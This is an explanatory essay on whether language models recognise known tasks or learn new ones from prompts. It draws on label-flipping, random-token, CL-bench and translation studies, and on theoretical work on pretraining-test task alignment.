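When OLMo 3 went back to solving sums after counting for a while, it used arithmetic it had already learned. Much of in-context learning could work this way. One interpretation is that a model stores many tasks during pretraining and the prompt only selects one of them. A stronger claim is that the model can also learn a task from the prompt that was not in its training data.

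### One prompt with different labels

Changing the labels in a prompt can separate these readings. Take these restaurant reviews:

```
The soup was cold = bad
Such friendly staff = good
Noisy and overpriced = bad
The best bread in town =
```

In task recognition, a model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it learned in pretraining, then answers using what it learned there. In task learning, it learns which outputs go with which inputs from the demonstrations themselves. The table shows the answer each process would produce for the last line.

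| Labels in the demonstrations | Task recognition alone | Task learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | good | good |
| Flipped, so complaints are "good" and praise is "bad" | good | bad |
| Arbitrary, so complaints are "lom" and praise is "zep" | A guess | zep |
| Random, with "good" or "bad" chosen by coin toss | good | A guess |

Early evidence favoured recognition. In 2022, Min and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-3, demonstrations with random labels, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell. The demonstrations still helped because they showed the models the possible labels, the kind of input text and the format.

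A year later, Wei and colleagues found that this depends on model size. Large models could follow flipped labels, while small models kept to the labels' usual meanings. Large models also did better with arbitrary labels, and some could learn to classify lists of numbers by a linear rule, a task where word meanings don't help.

Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in 2023, using random labels for recognition and abstract symbols for learning. Recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy but didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. This fits the 2022 result, since random labels contain nothing to learn and a model that relies on its pretraining will do well. Good scores with random labels show that recognition is often enough, but they don't show that the model can't learn.

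Later tests on pretraining checkpoints found that the balance between the two abilities shifts during training and differs across datasets, which makes the division between them less clear.

Even the flipped and arbitrary labels require very little learning. The model can already tell praise from complaints, so it only has to find out which label goes with each. With two labels, that is one bit of information, which a single demonstration supplies. A proper test of the ambitious reading requires tasks where the rule itself is new.

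### Rules made from random words

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built tasks out of randomly chosen tokens, so the prompts could not have appeared in the training text. One task is to give the word at a fixed position:

```
lamp river seven coat = river
paper moon uncle salt = moon
green table north egg =
```

The answer here is "table". In another task, the model reads a random sequence and has to continue it when it repeats. A harder version inserts different random tokens into the sequence each time. In a third task, the model has to find which input token determines the label among distractors.

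Niu and colleagues ran these tests on ten Pythia models and four Llama models, with 1,000 prompts per task. The table compares the largest Pythia model with a Llama base model that has fewer weights but was trained on far more text.

| Task | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated ten-token sequence | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with ten random tokens inserted | 70.7% | 93.7% |
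| Give the first of four words | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Give the second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Give the third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Give the fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Label by a key token, no distractors | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Label by a key token, ten distractors | 66.9% | 71.8% |

The copying scores rule out pure memorisation, because the model can't have stored a random sequence it has never seen. The word-position scores are harder to reconcile with a general procedure for working out rules. "Give the second word" is no more complicated than "give the fourth", yet Pythia is about as accurate on it as random guessing among the four words.

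Copying also worked less well with rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from each token's position in the tokenizer's list, where common tokens usually come early, because counting every token in the training text was impractical. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between list position and copying accuracy was −0.76. Every model did better on common whole words than on tokens drawn from anywhere in the list.

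Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against Olsson and colleagues' claim that models can copy a pattern whatever its tokens are. It's good evidence against the claim as stated. But a model gets little training on rare tokens, and even a general copying procedure would fail on tokens whose representations are barely distinguishable. The result therefore doesn't show that the procedure itself depends on token frequency.

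They conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm (a procedure that works the same way on any input). But it would be a mistake to assume the limits are permanent.

They argue that more training won't remove them, because the link with token frequency leveled off by about step 20,000 in every size of Pythia model they tested. Yet the Llama model did far better than Pythia when random tokens interrupted the sequence, so longer training or better data can evidently remove some of the difficulty. Later training can also bring it back, since the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored only 73.0% on that test.

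### Models that had never read a program

Random tokens guarantee that a prompt is new, but the kind of task may still be familiar because ordinary text is full of repeated sequences. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) instead excluded all computer programs by training models only on English text published before 1931. They trained the largest model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens.

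They then tested these models on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The prompt included other Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The models solved a few problems, and the number rose slowly with model size, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web.

Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

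Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but it is one success under a generous scoring rule, and a model that copies an example and varies it slightly will sometimes be right within 100 attempts. Some later text also got past their filter, since the 13-billion-weight model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and a little code could have got through too. Still, the models evidently used the examples to write in a notation that was almost or entirely absent from their training text. That text did include subtraction as the reverse of addition, so the success may combine an old idea with a new notation.

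### Learning from manuals, laws and data

People are more likely to ask current models to learn from a manual or a set of regulations than from a few word pairs. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CL-bench* to test this kind of learning, with 500 long contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented the material, altered real documents, or used obscure and recent sources. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it.

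Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so memory is little help. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

These scores probably understate how well the models learn, because an answer must meet every requirement on a list that averages 16.6 items. A model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The requirements also cover format, and 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained format errors. Errors in using the material itself were more common, as 55% of the failed answers ignored something relevant in the context, 62% misapplied it, and many did both.

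Most of the tasks require the model to apply rules stated in the context. In one category, the model has to work out laws from data or reason about a simulated environment, and the average score was only 11.8%. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring rules is harder than applying them. The results within the category support this less clearly. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, while tasks based on observational data and simulations lowered the category's average.

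CL-bench provides little evidence about learning from demonstrations. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced CL-bench's requirements to their sources and found that 71.6% came from explicit statements and only 2.0% from implicit examples. Dou and colleagues themselves describe the knowledge as new and the reasoning as something the model already has. A model that correctly applies an invented law has learned the law from the prompt, but it probably learned how to apply laws from its training.

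Models do even worse on messier material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested ten models on tasks that use group chats, personal archives and records of everyday behaviour, and the best model solved 19.3% of the tasks.

Invented languages offer another test, because a model can't have read text in them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of such languages in English, without example sentences. They chose rules that went against common patterns in text. In these initial results, at least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is hard to explain by word associations alone. But the models could follow the rules only because they already understood the English descriptions, so they were again applying familiar abilities to new material.

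### How much later training contributes

Nearly all these results come from models that were trained further after pretraining, and even a small amount of further training can make a large difference. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes an attempt to teach the skill directly. The researchers changed the names and numbers in 3,515 public documents so that a model that had memorised the originals would get the answers wrong. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without being shown it, then scored almost zero after the researchers rewrote the standard.

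A larger model wrote answers to questions about the altered documents. The researchers kept a question only if the model's answers met at least 60% of the requirements with the document and at most 30% without it, a difference of at least 40 percentage points being required as well. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 9,625 remaining questions.

| Training | CL-bench score |
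|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 13.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 16.9% |
| Example answers | 22.8% |
| Example answers, then reinforcement learning | 24.6% |

Fewer than 10,000 examples raised the score by two thirds, so it is risky to credit pretraining for a finished model's performance on CL-bench. Tencent's Hy4-preview had the highest score in the same study, 27.6%. The comparison included Gemma 4, a smaller Google model with 31 billion weights, which scored 15.4%, but not the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

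Such a fast gain may mean that the examples taught the model something new about using documents, or that they drew out an ability it already had. Some of the gain may also come from practice with the test's style, because the researchers chose documents to match 16 of CL-bench's 18 subcategories and wrote lists of requirements similar to the benchmark's.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) started from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which makes their results easier to interpret. They gave it a sentence to translate, along with dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar book. They trained it on one group of languages and tested it on others. The scores below measure character-level overlap between the output and a correct translation, from 0 to 1.

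| Model | Romansh varieties used in training | Five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on correct translations | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the languages it was trained on and halved its score on the others, as we would expect if it had learned the training languages rather than how to use the dictionary. Reinforcement learning rewarded any good translation, and it also improved the model's translation of languages left out of that training. The kind of later training therefore matters, as well as the amount.

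The base model's score of 0.18 is only weak evidence that pretraining alone had taught it to make some use of the reference material, because names and common letter sequences produce some overlap by themselves. The five languages were also new only to this stage of training. Wolof and Guarani, for example, both appear on the web, so the model may have read some of each during pretraining.

### How theory describes an unfamiliar task

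None of these tests measures how far a task is from the training text. Theorists can measure that distance in toy problems, where they know the distribution of tasks exactly. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression with a simplified one-layer network. Each task is a list of hidden numbers, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, but the test tasks can come from a different distribution than the pretraining tasks.

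The matrix $C_{\text{train}}$ describes how much the pretraining tasks vary in each direction, and $C_{\text{test}}$ does the same for the test tasks. For large problems, the part of the error that depends on how well the two match is

$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of hidden numbers and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ is large in directions that pretraining covered poorly. With unlimited pretraining tasks and sequences, it reduces to

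$$\mathcal{K} = \sigma^2\,(C_{\text{train}} + \sigma I)^{-2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the uncertainty that remains after the network has read the examples in the prompt, and it shrinks as their number grows. The network estimates each hidden number from the prompt and then pulls the estimate towards zero. It pulls hardest in directions where the pretraining tasks hardly varied, because there it has learned to treat any apparent signal as noise. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, this gives:

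| Variance of pretraining tasks in this direction | Share of the hidden number recovered | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the network learns nothing from the prompt, however clear the examples are. Adding pretraining tasks from the same distribution helps when the test tasks resemble them, but can raise the error otherwise. Letey and colleagues found that the same measure predicts how well ordinary nonlinear transformers do on regression.

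If something similar holds for text, the number of tasks in the training data matters less than whether the text varies in the way a new task requires. Names, dates and categories often change from one document to the next, but few documents depend on picking out the second of four unrelated words, which might be why Niu and colleagues' models did badly at it. This is only an analogy, because nobody has listed the ways tasks vary in text.

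Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study how common extreme tasks are. They measure this mainly with $q$, the highest power of a task's size that has a finite average. A small $q$ means a heavy tail, in which very unusual tasks appear fairly often.

Bayes' rule shows why a heavy-tailed distribution of pretraining tasks helps with unfamiliar tasks. Suppose each task is a single number, typical tasks are near 0, and the prompt comes from a task at 5. If pretraining tasks followed a standard normal distribution, a Bayesian learner would need 12.5 nats of evidence before it considered 5 as likely as 0. If they followed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it would need only 4.5. At one nat per demonstration, the learner would need 13 demonstrations in the first case and five in the second.

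The cost is that the network becomes harder to train reliably. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between its average loss on new tasks from the pretraining distribution and its loss on the training data. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

$$\frac{L\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{N}}\,\big(1 + A\sqrt{T} + B\,T\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training tasks and $T$ is the length of each sequence. $L$ measures how strongly the model's predictions react to earlier items, $A$ how strongly the task affects the data, and $B$ how strongly later items depend on earlier ones. Text has strong dependence of this kind. If the term with $B$ dominates and the other quantities stay fixed, doubling the length of the sequences requires eight times as many tasks to keep the same guarantee.

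The probability that the bound fails is at least $N e^{-q}$, which is about two in a million for 1,000 tasks and $q = 20$. For the t-distribution above, $q$ is 2 and this version of the guarantee never applies, because a few extreme tasks can distort what the network learns.

Text probably contains a long tail of rare tasks, which would help a model give weight to an unusual prompt, and training on trillions of tokens should reduce the drawback of such a tail. Azizian and Hasan see the same trade-off in Chan and colleagues' experiments, where a moderately skewed distribution worked best. But the connection is loose, because Chan and colleagues varied how often each character appeared, while the theory concerns how far tasks lie from the typical one.

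### What toy models can say about new tasks

In most toy experiments, a "new" task comes from the same family as the training tasks. The Omniglot networks were tested on unfamiliar characters, but still had to match one and copy its label. Above the task-diversity threshold, Raventós and colleagues' networks solved regression problems with new hidden numbers, but the problems were always linear. Azizian and Hasan also note that much of the earlier work draws its test tasks from the pretraining distribution. They cite three studies that went outside it, where networks extrapolated only to a limited extent. Even Letey and colleagues change only the distribution of the hidden numbers and keep the rule linear.

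These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn a procedure instead of a list of answers. They can't show that a model trained on one family of rules will learn another from its prompt. Researchers who have tried something close to this have had mostly discouraging results. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on topics not in their training text. Hahn and Goyal's networks could usually combine two functions that had never appeared together, but only when the prompt also gave the intermediate result.

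The language-model results fit this pattern fairly well. Models can attach new labels to familiar distinctions, apply invented laws, and change a plus to a minus in a language they have rarely or never seen. In each case, the prompt supplies the new material and training plausibly supplied the operations. But a model trained on trillions of tokens may have learned so many operations that it can do almost anything a user asks by recombining them. We can't use a toy model to find out how far this extends, because its designer chose its operations and nobody knows which ones a language model has learned.
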